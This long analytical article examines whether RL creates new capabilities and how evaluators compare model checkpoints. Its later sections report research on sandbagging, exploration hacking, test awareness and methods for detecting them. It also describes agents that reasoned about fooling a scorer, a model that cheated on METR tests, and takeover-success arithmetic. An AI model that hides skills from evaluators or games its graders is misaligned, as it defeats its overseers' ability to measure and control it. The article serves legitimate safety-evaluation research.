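If RL only strengthens successes, it is hard to see how it could ever teach a model to solve a problem it always fails. In GRPO, the algorithm that most of these studies used, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. The strength with which training reinforces an attempt is

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

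When every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, so the update from that problem is zero. *POPE* (2026) explains that longer training doesn't help with such problems, because the model keeps improving only on easier ones.

Developers can get around this by changing the tasks or the scoring. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a graph-search task that their model never solved. Several more sophisticated training methods failed, but adding easier versions of the task to the training set eventually enabled the model to solve the original one. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) instead gave partial credit for programs that passed some of their tests. For about 450 training steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems completely. After training switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the model learned to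 solve nearly all of them. A developer who had stopped after 400 steps might well have concluded that RL could not teach this skill.

More recent studies also report gains that persist when models get many attempts at each problem. *AuXSpec* (2026) used RL to train a model with 27 billion weights to write formal descriptions of what a program should do. The trained model solved 88.2% of the problems within 8 attempts, more than the starting model solved within 256. When both had 256 attempts, the trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The training algorithm also matters. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave three models 4,096 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem. The one trained with a new objective solved three problems that neither the base model nor the GRPO-trained model solved.

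### Combining known skills

A model might know how to find a weak password and how to move between two machines, but never have done one after the other. Learning to combine them would give it a new ability, even though both parts were old. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that RL can teach new skills this way. They tested the idea with artificial operations on strings of text, which let them control which skills the model already had. *Composition-RL* (2026) found something similar with less artificial problems and models of 4 to 30 billion weights. RL that included two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems well above what RL without them achieved, from 40% to 69% for the smallest model and from 58% to 78% for the largest.

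In other experiments, models often failed to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL made models good at separate mathematical skills, but they usually failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. They almost never solved problems that needed a new kind of strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL improved a model's performance on chained problems only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some short chains, even though the model had all the separate skills without them.

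Most of this disagreement probably comes down to what the models practised. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) directly compared training on single skills with training on tasks that combine them. Single-skill training did not reliably help with combined tasks, while combined-task training improved performance on those tasks and mostly preserved or improved the single skills. The result in *Select and Improve* also fits the formula above, if models that had never seen a chain almost never completed one, leaving RL little to reinforce. For a developer, this means a run on long, realistic tasks is more likely to create new combinations than a run on short exercises, even if both cover the same skills.

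### Models that act over many turns

Most of the evidence for the sceptical view comes from models that write one answer and stop. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that RL might add more when a model can act, see the result and try something else.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer questions using a search tool. On questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the RL-trained model was slightly worse with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but better with 64 (81% against 77%). This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the model could do.

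The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. Out of 100 questions, five were solvable only after RL and one was solvable only before it. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems that the run had not trained on, each model solved three that the other missed. If the base model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, it will fail all 64 attempts more often than not, and the question will look unsolvable.

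*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences with models of 4 and 8 billion weights. The table shows how often the 4-billion-weight model solved programming tasks within eight attempts, depending on how many of the usual ten turns it was allowed.

| Share of the turn limit | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
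| 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% |
| 50% | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| 75% | 47.3% | 56.0% |
| 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% |

To find out where the gain came from, Zhu and colleagues put the base model and the RL-trained model in identical situations partway through a task and scored their next actions. The RL-trained model chose better in only 47% of situations on programming tasks and 43% on a navigation game. When they inserted a mistake just before the models took over, the RL-trained model chose better in about two thirds of cases, and it went on to complete 38.5% of the programming tasks, against 22.9% for the base model. So RL had mainly taught the model to recover from errors and keep going. Whether that is a new ability or better use of old ones depends partly on definitions, because the base model gave most of the individual actions a reasonable probability but rarely combined them into a success.

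### From small open models to frontier runs

None of these studies compares a leading company's model before and after a large RL run. Wen and colleagues note that the cost of RL has kept most research to models of up to 32 billion weights. The runs are also narrow and short. Zhai and colleagues trained on 200 questions, and the longest run in Yue and colleagues' table had 450 steps.

A frontier run probably differs in ways that support both answers. A stronger base model will occasionally solve harder problems, which gives RL more successes to reinforce but also means that more of the final ability was already there. Longer runs on more varied tasks give a model more chances to progress from easy problems to hard ones and to practise combining skills. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger runs would eventually beat the base model at every k. McFadyen and colleagues found that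 newer frontier models solve tasks that older ones could not, but those models also differ in their pre-training.

The finding that RL can greatly improve reliability is the most likely to carry over, because it appears in nearly every study and follows from how the algorithm works. The claim that RL adds nothing else is much less likely to hold for long runs on agent tasks. Developers also rarely compare a base model with a finished one. Their old checkpoint has usually already had a lot of RL, so they need to find out what the latest RL training added.

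### Should developers test the base model?

If RL can narrow what a model does, testing only the finished model might miss skills it still has. In an online debate, one participant worried that Google DeepMind tested for dangerous capabilities only after the training that makes a model helpful and harmless, which might teach a model to stop showing a skill without removing it. The participant imagined a chess program that trainers reward for keeping games close and punish for winning. It would never beat anyone, but it would have to play very well to lose narrowly every time. Testing the base model as well seemed a sensible precaution, though it would not reveal skills that the later training had both strengthened and hidden.

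Another participant replied that training usually improves the relevant skills rather than hiding them, because companies want their models to be good at programming and long independent work. Base models are bad at such work even with careful prompting. The base version of GPT-4, for instance, performed poorly in METR's tests. Refusals are a problem for tasks such as hacking or making biological weapons, but a little fine-tuning can probably remove them. It is therefore better to test a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions as well as it can without refusing. The first participant agreed that such a model would score higher, possibly much higher, but was uneasy about anyone training one.

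A third participant argued that base models seem less capable than they are when evaluators present tasks as a conversation. Most of the chess in their training data is lists of moves, for example, so evaluators should give them such a list to continue.

For takeover risk, the case for the helpful-only model is stronger, because a takeover attempt would involve long tasks, where base models are weakest. But the results from Yue and colleagues suggest a limited use for the base model. Their base model solved four AIME problems that the RL-trained version did not, so testing only the RL-trained version would have missed them. Where a program can easily check answers, a few hundred attempts with the base model could reveal skills that later training has made rare. A developer comparing two checkpoints would do best to make a helpful-only version of each by the same method.

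### Reliability alone can create an operational capability

As in the earlier example of a 100-step task, suppose that any mistake ends the attempt. A model that gets each of n steps right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, finishes with probability pⁿ. For a task of 32 steps, the number in AISI's simulated network attack, raising p from 90% to 98% gives

0.90³² ≈ 3%
0.98³² ≈ 52%

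The old checkpoint could already do each step nine times out of ten, so the run added no new skill, but it made the model about 15 times as likely to complete the whole task.

The many-attempts test would barely register this change. With 20 attempts, the old checkpoint would finish the task at least once about half the time, and with 100 attempts, about 97% of the time. A researcher would correctly conclude that it could already do the task. But a model attempting a takeover might not get 20 attempts. Suppose it can keep trying until people notice a failure and shut it down, and they notice half of all failures. The old checkpoint would then have about a 7% chance of succeeding before being shut down, and the new one about 69%. In practice, the run created an operational capability, even if RL only made existing abilities easier to use.

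The dispute still affects what to do about the old checkpoint. If the run taught something new, the old weights are less dangerous than the new ones. If it only improved reliability, someone who has stolen the old weights may be able to make up much of the difference with a short training run. Retrying failed steps might be enough if the thief can check each step in private. With two tries at every step, a model with 90% reliability per step completes each one 99% of the time and all 32 in 72% of attempts.

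### When steps are not independent

Real tasks rarely fit the formula exactly. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes has a better chance of finishing than pⁿ. If it gets each step right 90% of the time at first but repairs 80% of its errors, only 2% of steps end in failure, and its chance of finishing is again 52%. A run could therefore produce the whole improvement through better error repair, without making first tries more accurate, which is close to what Zhu and colleagues observed. A test of short, separate steps would not detect this improvement at all.

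Mistakes may also cluster. Suppose a model understands the target network in half of its attempts and gets 99.9% of steps right in those, but only 80.1% in the others. It still averages 90%, but it finishes about 48% of the time instead of 3%. If the old checkpoint was like this, it was already far more dangerous than its average reliability suggested, and a run that improves the average might add much less than the formula predicts.

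Other departures make success less likely. If the model lacks a skill that one of the 32 steps requires, it will fail every time, however reliable it becomes at the other 31. A training run that adds only that skill could then matter more than any gain in reliability. An early mistake can also make later steps harder, for example by alerting a defender or causing the model to misidentify the machine it controls.

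Evaluators therefore can't calculate the chance of success on a long task by multiplying scores from short ones. They need to run some long tasks in full with both checkpoints. They can also start some attempts just after a deliberate mistake, as Zhu and colleagues did, to see whether the new checkpoint recovers better.

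## What can be concluded if the model may not be trying?

Equal token budgets, paired tasks and separately tuned scaffolds make a comparison of two checkpoints fair only if both do their best. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can mean that the model couldn't do the tasks, or that it could and didn't. Similarly, a student who does badly on a French oral exam may know little French, or may know it well and want to stay out of the advanced class, and the examiner can't tell which from the answers alone.

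*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes two ways that sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can affect safety. A model may hide a dangerous skill to avoid restrictions on its use, or it may withhold effort from work that safety depends on, such as checking code for security flaws. The first is the problem for capability tests. A model can also hide a skill during reinforcement learning (RL) by avoiding successful actions so that training has nothing to reinforce, which is called exploration hacking. Evaluators who use RL to find out what a model can do may then see a flat score and conclude that the skill is missing.

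### When only one checkpoint holds back

Suppose the old checkpoint can solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks and the new one can solve 60%. Suppose also that a checkpoint that holds back scores 15 percentage points below its ability.

| Which checkpoint holds back | Old score | New score | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Both | 25% | 45% | 20 points |
| Only the new one | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
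| Only the old one | 25% | 60% | 35 points |

If both models hold back by the same amount, the difference between their scores is still correct, although each score is too low. If only the new model holds back, the comparison misses three quarters of the gain. Adding more tasks would make that figure more precise but would not correct the error.

The new checkpoint may be more likely than the old one to hold back. To sandbag, a model has to recognise a test, work out what a high score would lead to, and prefer to avoid that outcome. A training run that makes a model better at reasoning about its situation could give it the first two abilities along with the dangerous skill. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that during RL aimed only at capabilities, models can become more likely to mention that they are being tested.

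### What a null result is worth

Suppose that before testing a new checkpoint, its developer thinks there is a 30% chance that it has some dangerous skill. If the skill is there and the model tries, the test reveals it 90% of the time. If the skill isn't there, the test never reports it. The test finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has the skill anyway is

0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%

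Now suppose that a model with the skill also holds back undetected 20% of the time. The test then misses the skill in that 20% of cases and in a tenth of the remaining 80%, which makes 28% in all. The same null result leaves

0.3 × 0.28 / (0.3 × 0.28 + 0.7) ≈ 11%

The possibility of sandbagging nearly triples the remaining risk, from 4% to 11%, and limits how much more testing can reduce it. If the model always tries, a second independent test that finds nothing lowers the risk from 4% to about 0.4%. If the model may be holding back, and would do so on both tests, the second test lowers the risk only from 11% to about 8%. Even a perfect test would leave it just under 8%, because a model that holds back would pass that too.

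The conclusion also depends on the developer's starting estimate. With a prior of 60%, which might be reasonable after a long run on programming tasks, the estimated chance that the model has the capability falls after the null result to 13% if the model always tries, and to 30% if it holds back a fifth of the time.

Nobody has measured the 20%, and it is the hardest number in the calculation to estimate. A developer can try to lower it by arguing that the model is unlikely to sandbag, or by training the model in a way that would remove sandbagging and then retesting it.

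### Clymer's argument that training removes underperformance

Joshua Clymer sets out both approaches in the Redwood Research post on when elicitation bounds risk. He considers three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging. The model may be unable to think of sandbagging as a strategy. Its scores may follow the trend from earlier models, which a sandbagging model might find hard to imitate. And it may do better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models normally do, whereas a careless sandbagger would fail some easy problems while solving harder ones.

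Clymer thought that models at the time could barely reason about deception in this way, but that is no longer a safe assumption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 reasoned about how an automated scorer would judge them and how to fool it. Trends and patterns of scores are still useful for skills such as programming, where developers know roughly what to expect, but much less useful for a skill with no established trend.

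If a model holds back on many tasks, it will do worse at things its developers want it to do well, and they will keep training it until it improves. Ordinary training to produce a helpful-only model should therefore remove most widespread underperformance, such as a general aversion to harmful requests. Underperformance confined to a few important tasks could survive this training, though the gap between the model's results on those tasks and its other results may stand out.

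If the model may not be trying, the developer can train it on the dangerous skill itself. Clymer's argument that this works has three premises, and any of them could be false.

**Training can correct a model that holds back on the final test only if it also holds back on the training tasks.** Randomly assigning tasks to training and testing would solve this if there were enough of them. But if evaluators have ten dangerous tasks, use five for each, and the model holds back on exactly one, half the time that task will be in the test set, where training can't correct it. Evaluators may also make the two sets differ on purpose, to avoid teaching the model the answers. If the training demonstrations are written by people, the model may be able to tell them from its own writing and treat them differently. To address this, Clymer describes inserting human passages at irregular points in the model's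 own output. Evaluators can also check whether the model is much better at predicting good work than at producing it.

**The training signal penalises underperformance.** For this to hold, graders must be able to tell the model's best work from worse work, and people who write examples must match what the model can do at its best. They can take longer than the model, since a person can spend a week checking or constructing an action that took it five minutes. This premise is more likely to hold for exploits, which a program can often check, than for persuasion.

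**Training removes what it penalises.** Clymer thinks supervised fine-tuning is likely to stop a model from holding back, because "don't hold back" is a simple rule, much like "don't refuse", and developers can remove refusals with very few examples. But producing enough examples may be too expensive, and training may leave rare sandbagging in place because it has little effect on the average score. If a model holds back on 5 of 1,000 tasks, which could be the ones that matter most, correcting this raises its average by at most half a percentage point.

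RL has the added problem of exploration hacking. Clymer's remedy is to have people suggest a strategy and check that the model follows it competently. Evaluators could automate much of this by having one model propose the strategies a thoughtful person would suggest and another check the attempts. If the results looked suspiciously poor, a person would write better actions for the model to learn from.

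### Experiments with models built to underperform

Researchers can test the third premise by building a model that underperforms, since they then know how well it can do. They give it to evaluators, or act as evaluators themselves, and see how much of the lost performance the evaluators can recover.

In an early experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) used password-locked models, which perform at full ability when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the locked skill, according to a summary of the result in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026). *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL also largely succeeded. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of recovering locked skills, including solved examples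 in the prompt and training against refusals, and found that methods using fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

A few demonstrations can't teach a model much programming or mathematics, so these results support Clymer's point that the rule to unlearn is simple. In a more extreme case, other researchers could often make a model trained to imitate a weaker one perform much better by training it repeatedly on as few as two low-quality examples, which can't have contained much worth learning. But a password-locked model only copies a weak model, and doesn't reason about the test or adapt to what the evaluators do.

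Ryd and colleagues (2026) set evaluators a harder problem, described in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*. One team trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers, which it did in up to 90% of cases. Another team tried to restore its performance on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming. The second team had no supervisor as capable as the model, so it had to rely on GPT-4o-mini, the even weaker Llama 3.1-8B, or ten examples with verified answers. The first team knew exactly what training the second would use and could prepare the model for it, so the results should be conservative.

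| Training | Source of examples or grades | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | GPT-4o-mini | 85–94% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1-8B | 40% on mathematics |
| Fine-tuning | Ten verified examples | 83–99% |
| RL | Weaker models | Almost none on mathematics in nearly all runs |
| RL | Ten verified examples | Failed |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | Weaker models, including Llama 3.1-8B | 88–99% |

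With a weak supervisor, RL alone mostly taught the model to produce answers that looked right to the supervisor. When RL used verified examples instead, the model gave too few correct answers for RL to reinforce. Fine-tuning the model first solved this by breaking its habit of answering wrongly, so it gave some correct answers that RL could build on. Fine-tuning followed by RL worked even when the first team had already taught the model to deceive its supervisor.

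For dangerous-capability tests, the row with ten verified examples may be the most useful. An evaluator who can check exploits automatically can easily collect ten that work, and ten is too few to teach the skill from nothing. The results also suggest that evaluators shouldn't take a flat RL curve as evidence that a skill is missing until they have tried some fine-tuning.

The method works much less well if the model can tell training from real use. In a version of the experiment where it could, the share of performance recovered with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, the RL stage partly undid the gains from fine-tuning. The Decoder concludes that the system settings, prompt formats and background information have to be the same in training and real use.

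Ryd and colleagues could calculate these percentages because they knew how good the model had been, which an evaluator of a new checkpoint doesn't know. Suppose the model could score 70% but scores 7% when it holds back, and training raises that to 25%. The evaluator has recovered only 36% of the model's ability, but the result looks as if they got the most out of a weak model.

In 2026, Jang and colleagues showed that models can be trained to resist RL meant to bring out a skill. But evaluators could detect these models and quickly recover the skill with supervised fine-tuning.

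### Looking inside the model

Evaluators with access to a model's weights can use more than its answers to check whether it is holding back. The simplest method, which Tice and colleagues proposed in 2025, is to add random noise to the weights. Noise makes an ordinary model steadily worse. If a model is holding back, the noise may disrupt that behavior before it disrupts the skill, so the score goes up. A higher score after adding noise is therefore good reason to suspect sandbagging.

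*What Lies Beyond Perception* tested the effect of noise on two models fine-tuned to underperform unless a password was present. Noise raised both models' scores when the password was absent, but made no appreciable difference when it was present and the models were already performing at their best. The runs with the password serve as a control, showing that noise doesn't simply improve these models.

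More targeted methods try to find the parts of the model responsible for sandbagging. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) explains how sandbagging arises inside models built to underperform, which could help an auditor design interventions to bring out the withheld skill. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) intervenes on groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. It compares this method with adding noise, putting solved examples in the prompt, and starting the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to a correct answer. One of its benchmarks, WMDP, tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybercrime.

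These methods are better at flagging possible sandbagging than at measuring a capability. Noise that leaves a model able to answer a short question may still ruin a 32-step attack on a network, so a noisy model's score is only a lower bound on what the model could do without the noise. If noise doesn't raise the score, the model may have no hidden skill, or the noise may have disrupted the skill as much as it disrupted the sandbagging. *A Causal Model* also warns that the same understanding could help someone train a model whose sandbagging is harder to remove.

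### Do unmodified models hold back?

All of these experiments except part of the noise research used models trained to underperform. Developers need to know whether an ordinary model would underperform if it learned that a test measures dangerous capabilities, and there is much less evidence about that.

Haroen and colleagues studied a similar question in October 2026. They gave an open model, Kimi K2.6, ordinary questions about data analysis. In one condition, they added a note saying that the questions were part of a test of dangerous capabilities and that models with high scores would lose some of their abilities. The model then sandbagged, giving deliberately wrong answers to 43% of the questions it had answered correctly without the note. Fine-tuning it on invented documents that described the test as real (synthetic document finetuning) raised the rate to 96%. Without the note, the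 model never sandbagged, before or after the fine-tuning.

However, Haroen and colleagues had instructed the model to underperform on dangerous-capability tests, so the 43% doesn't tell us how often an unmodified model would do so. The experiment does show how much sandbagging can depend on what the model believes. Before the fine-tuning, the model often doubted that the test was what the note claimed, and answered honestly, but afterwards it had almost no doubts. The effect also appeared in six other versions of the scenario, where the rate rose from 47% to 86%.

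Evaluators could use the same comparison as a check, giving a checkpoint ordinary tasks with and without a label that says they measure danger, and seeing whether its score drops. The model must clearly be able to do the tasks, so that a drop can't be due to a lack of skill. Fine-tuning the model on invented documents would make the label more convincing. If the new checkpoint's score drops and the old one's doesn't, the developer has a reason to distrust a small measured gain on the real tests. Haroen and colleagues stress that finding no drop is weaker evidence, because the model may not have believed the documents.

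*What Lies Beyond Perception* reports an experiment that used an incentive instead of an instruction. The prompt told a model to do its best, but the model also found a developer's note that gave it a reason to do badly. The model underperformed, and removing a phrase about monitoring from the prompt restored its full performance. Adding noise could also raise its score. This is closer to a model choosing to hold back, but the experimenters still supplied the incentive, and results from one such setting can't show how often the behaviour would arise in a normal test.

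Before building their own test cases, Haroen and colleagues looked for unmodified models that hide their aims under observation. They put 13 open models in situations where misbehaving would let the model avoid a threat, such as being shut down. None showed signs of behaving well only because it was being watched. Most either declined to misbehave out of honesty or misbehaved despite knowing it was a test. This is mildly reassuring, but these were not capability tests, and several of the models came from the same families. Even if the 13 models had been picked independently from a large population, finding none would be compatible with about a fifth of that population having the trait.

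On programming tasks, current models more often try too hard to score well than hold back. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated to get higher scores in METR's tests, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident went to great lengths to pass theirs. Developers reward models for high scores on such tasks throughout RL, so we would expect this behavior. It is some evidence against sandbagging on programming tasks, but little evidence about tests of persuasion or sabotage, for which models have had less training.

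### Awareness of being tested

A model can't hold back selectively on tests unless it can recognise them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic, its developer, still considered the model safe but called the finding an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that had tested the model for deception, couldn't rule out that this awareness had affected the test results.

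How often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable measure of how well it recognizes tests. In one set of tests for sabotage of safety research, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36% for the older Sonnet 4.5. But when the testers asked directly, the Opus preview was slightly better than Sonnet at telling such tests from ordinary use.

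If a model recognises that it is being tested, evaluators can no longer assume that it would be unable to hold back if it had a reason to. This doesn't imply that the model is sandbagging, since it may respond to the test by trying harder.

### Anthropic's assessments

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the model probably couldn't sandbag on tests of mathematics and software engineering, because its training had rewarded it for doing well on similar tasks. Anthropic found sandbagging harder to rule out on tests of the ability to sabotage, but still thought it unlikely, given its other evidence about the model's aims.

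The argument about mathematics and software is close to Clymer's and is reasonable if the tests resemble the training tasks. It is weaker for a test such as breaking into a network undetected, which shares many skills with programming but looks quite different to the model. The argument about sabotage tests depends on judgements about the model's propensities, so it isn't independent evidence that a low score reflects low ability.

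Anthropic also described exercises in which it hid known problems in models and then tried to find them. In one, automated tests identified the problem in 7 of 10 cases. One of the three misses was a model that passively held back on research, which was easy to confuse with ordinary weakness. That miss is informative because a low test score can be misread in the same way. Ten cases give only a rough detection rate, and the models were older and less capable than Opus 4.6. Anthropic believed its methods had since improved substantially, but hadn't fully retested them on its most capable models.

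In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its new Risk Report also took sandbagging more seriously. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought it possible that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic also said models might temporarily perform worse on dangerous-capability tests, either because people had told them to or because they chose to. A model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. But a model might also do badly on a test that requires deception because it is reluctant to be dishonest. The low score would then reflect a good propensity and would be weak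 evidence about its ability.

Anthropic responded by making tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real work inside the company. It also kept other evidence that doesn't depend on realism, such as evidence from monitoring models in use. Monitoring can catch a model doing something in real work that it had failed to do in a test, but only after the developer has started using it.

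Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, was less confident than the company. He wrote that much of Anthropic's evidence that its models lack strong hidden abilities came from tests, which is where a model with such abilities would hide them. He agreed that developers would probably catch deliberate sandbagging over time, but thought them less likely to notice a model that did worse because it lacked motivation. He also argued that a model's awareness of being tested undermines the tests far more if the model is dangerously misaligned. The 20% in the Bayesian example is therefore an average over very different cases. It might be close to zero for a well-intentioned model and 80% for one planning a takeover attempt, so a null result is least reliable for the models that developers most need to detect.

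### How far the experiments carry over

The main limit of the recovery experiments is that researchers deliberately built the models to underperform. A model that came to underperform during training might do so by a different mechanism, so methods that work on the deliberately built models might fail on it.

Sandbagging by a real model could be harder or easier to overcome than the sandbagging in Ryd and colleagues' experiment. Theirs came from a narrow round of fine-tuning, so it may have been shallower and easier to remove than a habit that developed over a long training run. Their tasks were also short and had a single step, whereas a long piece of research or programming offers many more places to do slightly worse. On the other hand, one team had deliberately prepared the model against the other team's methods, and a real model might have had no such preparation.

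Clymer sees two further problems. A very capable model might also hold back in the experiments meant to show that elicitation works, and checking for this would require the same methods being tested. And researchers can only hide a skill they already know how to bring out, so the experiments can't cover skills nobody has yet elicited from any model. He still thinks the experiments can provide fairly strong evidence. If removing underperformance is mostly a matter of unlearning a simple rule, the mechanism behind the underperformance shouldn't matter much, and success in removing several very different artificial examples of it would support this.

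The Bayesian example shows roughly how much such methods could help. Suppose that after the null result, evaluators fine-tune the new checkpoint on a few verified examples, apply RL, test it again and still find nothing. If this procedure would have exposed four out of five models that hold back undetected, the 20% falls to 4%, and the chance that the skill is present falls from 11% to 5–6%. If it would have exposed only half of them, because real sandbagging is harder to remove than the artificial kind, the chance that the skill is present is about 7.5%.

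Evaluators should give the old checkpoint the same treatment. If ten examples raise the new checkpoint's score by 20 points and the old one's by 2, the new checkpoint had a skill it wasn't showing. This doesn't prove that it was holding back on purpose (sandbagging), because it may have misunderstood the answer format. Sandbagging would be the more likely explanation if its score rose when evaluators added random noise to the model, or fell when they labeled an easy task as dangerous.

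## How do developers decide whether a run has added dangerous capabilities?

Fine-tuning two checkpoints and running hundreds of paired tasks takes too long to do after every change to a model, so developers need a rule for when to test again. Anthropic published the first such rule in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. All three rules were based on "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with half the compute, switching to it counts as doubling the compute.

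| Policy | Test again after this increase in effective compute | Or after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4× | 3 months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2× | a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6× (as an aim) | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4× | 6 months of fine-tuning and other elicitation work |

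OpenAI's rule was part of a wider policy that limited both the release and the further development of a model based on its risk level, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in the policy database AGORA.

Any such interval assumes a limit on how much a model can improve between tests. Suppose a score of 60% on a hacking test would indicate a dangerous level of capability. If a model might gain 15 points before the next test, and better elicitation might add 10 points to what the evaluators measured, the developer has to act at 60 − 15 − 10 = 35%. The compute multiple was meant to limit the 15-point gain between tests.

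Reinforcement learning weakened the link between training compute and capability. If each RL run adds 10% to the compute used so far, a model can go through 14 runs without reaching a 4× increase. A developer could instead estimate how much extra pre-training would have produced the same gain, and count that. But the estimate depends heavily on the test used, as Davidson and colleagues' results showed. Longer inference isn't counted as training, although it can let a model do harder tasks.

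Training compute still helps decide which models the law covers. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But compute is much less useful for deciding which of two checkpoints from the same company needs a closer look.

### The rules in force

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) explained that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". OpenAI responded with a growing set of automated tests that it can run frequently. Experts do slower "deep dives" to check that these tests measure the right things.

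Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI compares the results with two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees its decisions.

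These levels cover only some of the capabilities a takeover attempt would need. OpenAI applies them to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the 2025 update, it put long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards in a separate group of "research categories", for which it was still developing threat models and tests. It also removed persuasion from the framework. So if a run made a model able to work unsupervised for a week, that could matter a lot for takeover risk without crossing any formal threshold.

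OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, fills part of this gap. It includes three tiers for loss of control. At the second tier, a model is about as good as an expert at complex, sustained work and can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. At the third, a model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and people who monitor it can't reliably rule out that it is evading their control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts about self-improvement. The second tier is hard to test for, because a model that belongs there could hide its abilities from the tests.

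The same framework treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in the real world. Yet it also uses some tests to help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, which a lower bound alone can't do. To address this, OpenAI applies "appropriate safety margins" and makes a holistic judgement. It has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it couldn't show otherwise, which rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is below it. But the framework doesn't quantify the margins, and a margin that is large enough after a month of fine-tuning might be far too small after a day of prompting.

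The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is more explicit about effort. Companies that sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, to guard against both weak elicitation and sandbagging, and to at least match what a realistic misuser could get out of the model. They also agree to update their report to the EU's AI Office when a model's capabilities change materially, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models. The code's examples of material changes include further post-training, new tools and more inference compute, which the early compute rules mostly missed. Matching a realistic misuser is a less useful standard for takeover attempts, because a model acting for itself may find strategies that no human misuser would think of.

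Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, relies heavily on periodic risk reports in which the company sets out its evidence and argues for a conclusion. The critic Nathan Calvin objects that this version abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. He also objects that a separate compliance framework, which Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy, places no binding limits on internal use. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by citing, among other things, the company's delay of Mythos. If Calvin is right, the policy requires Anthropic to explain a worrying test result but not to take any particular action in response.

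Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework and uses early warning tests to flag a model before it reaches one. The company combines automated tests with manual attempts by specialist teams to defeat a model's safeguards, according to Business Standard's November 2026 article *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The article adds that companies still do much of this testing themselves. An earlier article, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, criticized DeepMind for not saying what its thresholds were or what would change its mind.

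Companies mostly compare a new model with a threshold, so they can apply these rules without retesting the old one. That may be enough to decide on release, but it doesn't show what a run added. When companies cite an older model, the comparison can rest on very little evidence. The same critique quotes Anthropic's results on four network-hacking challenges, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 had solved none and Claude Opus 4 solved two. If two equally good models got different results on two challenges, both differences would favour the same model half the time. On a second set of challenges, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better.

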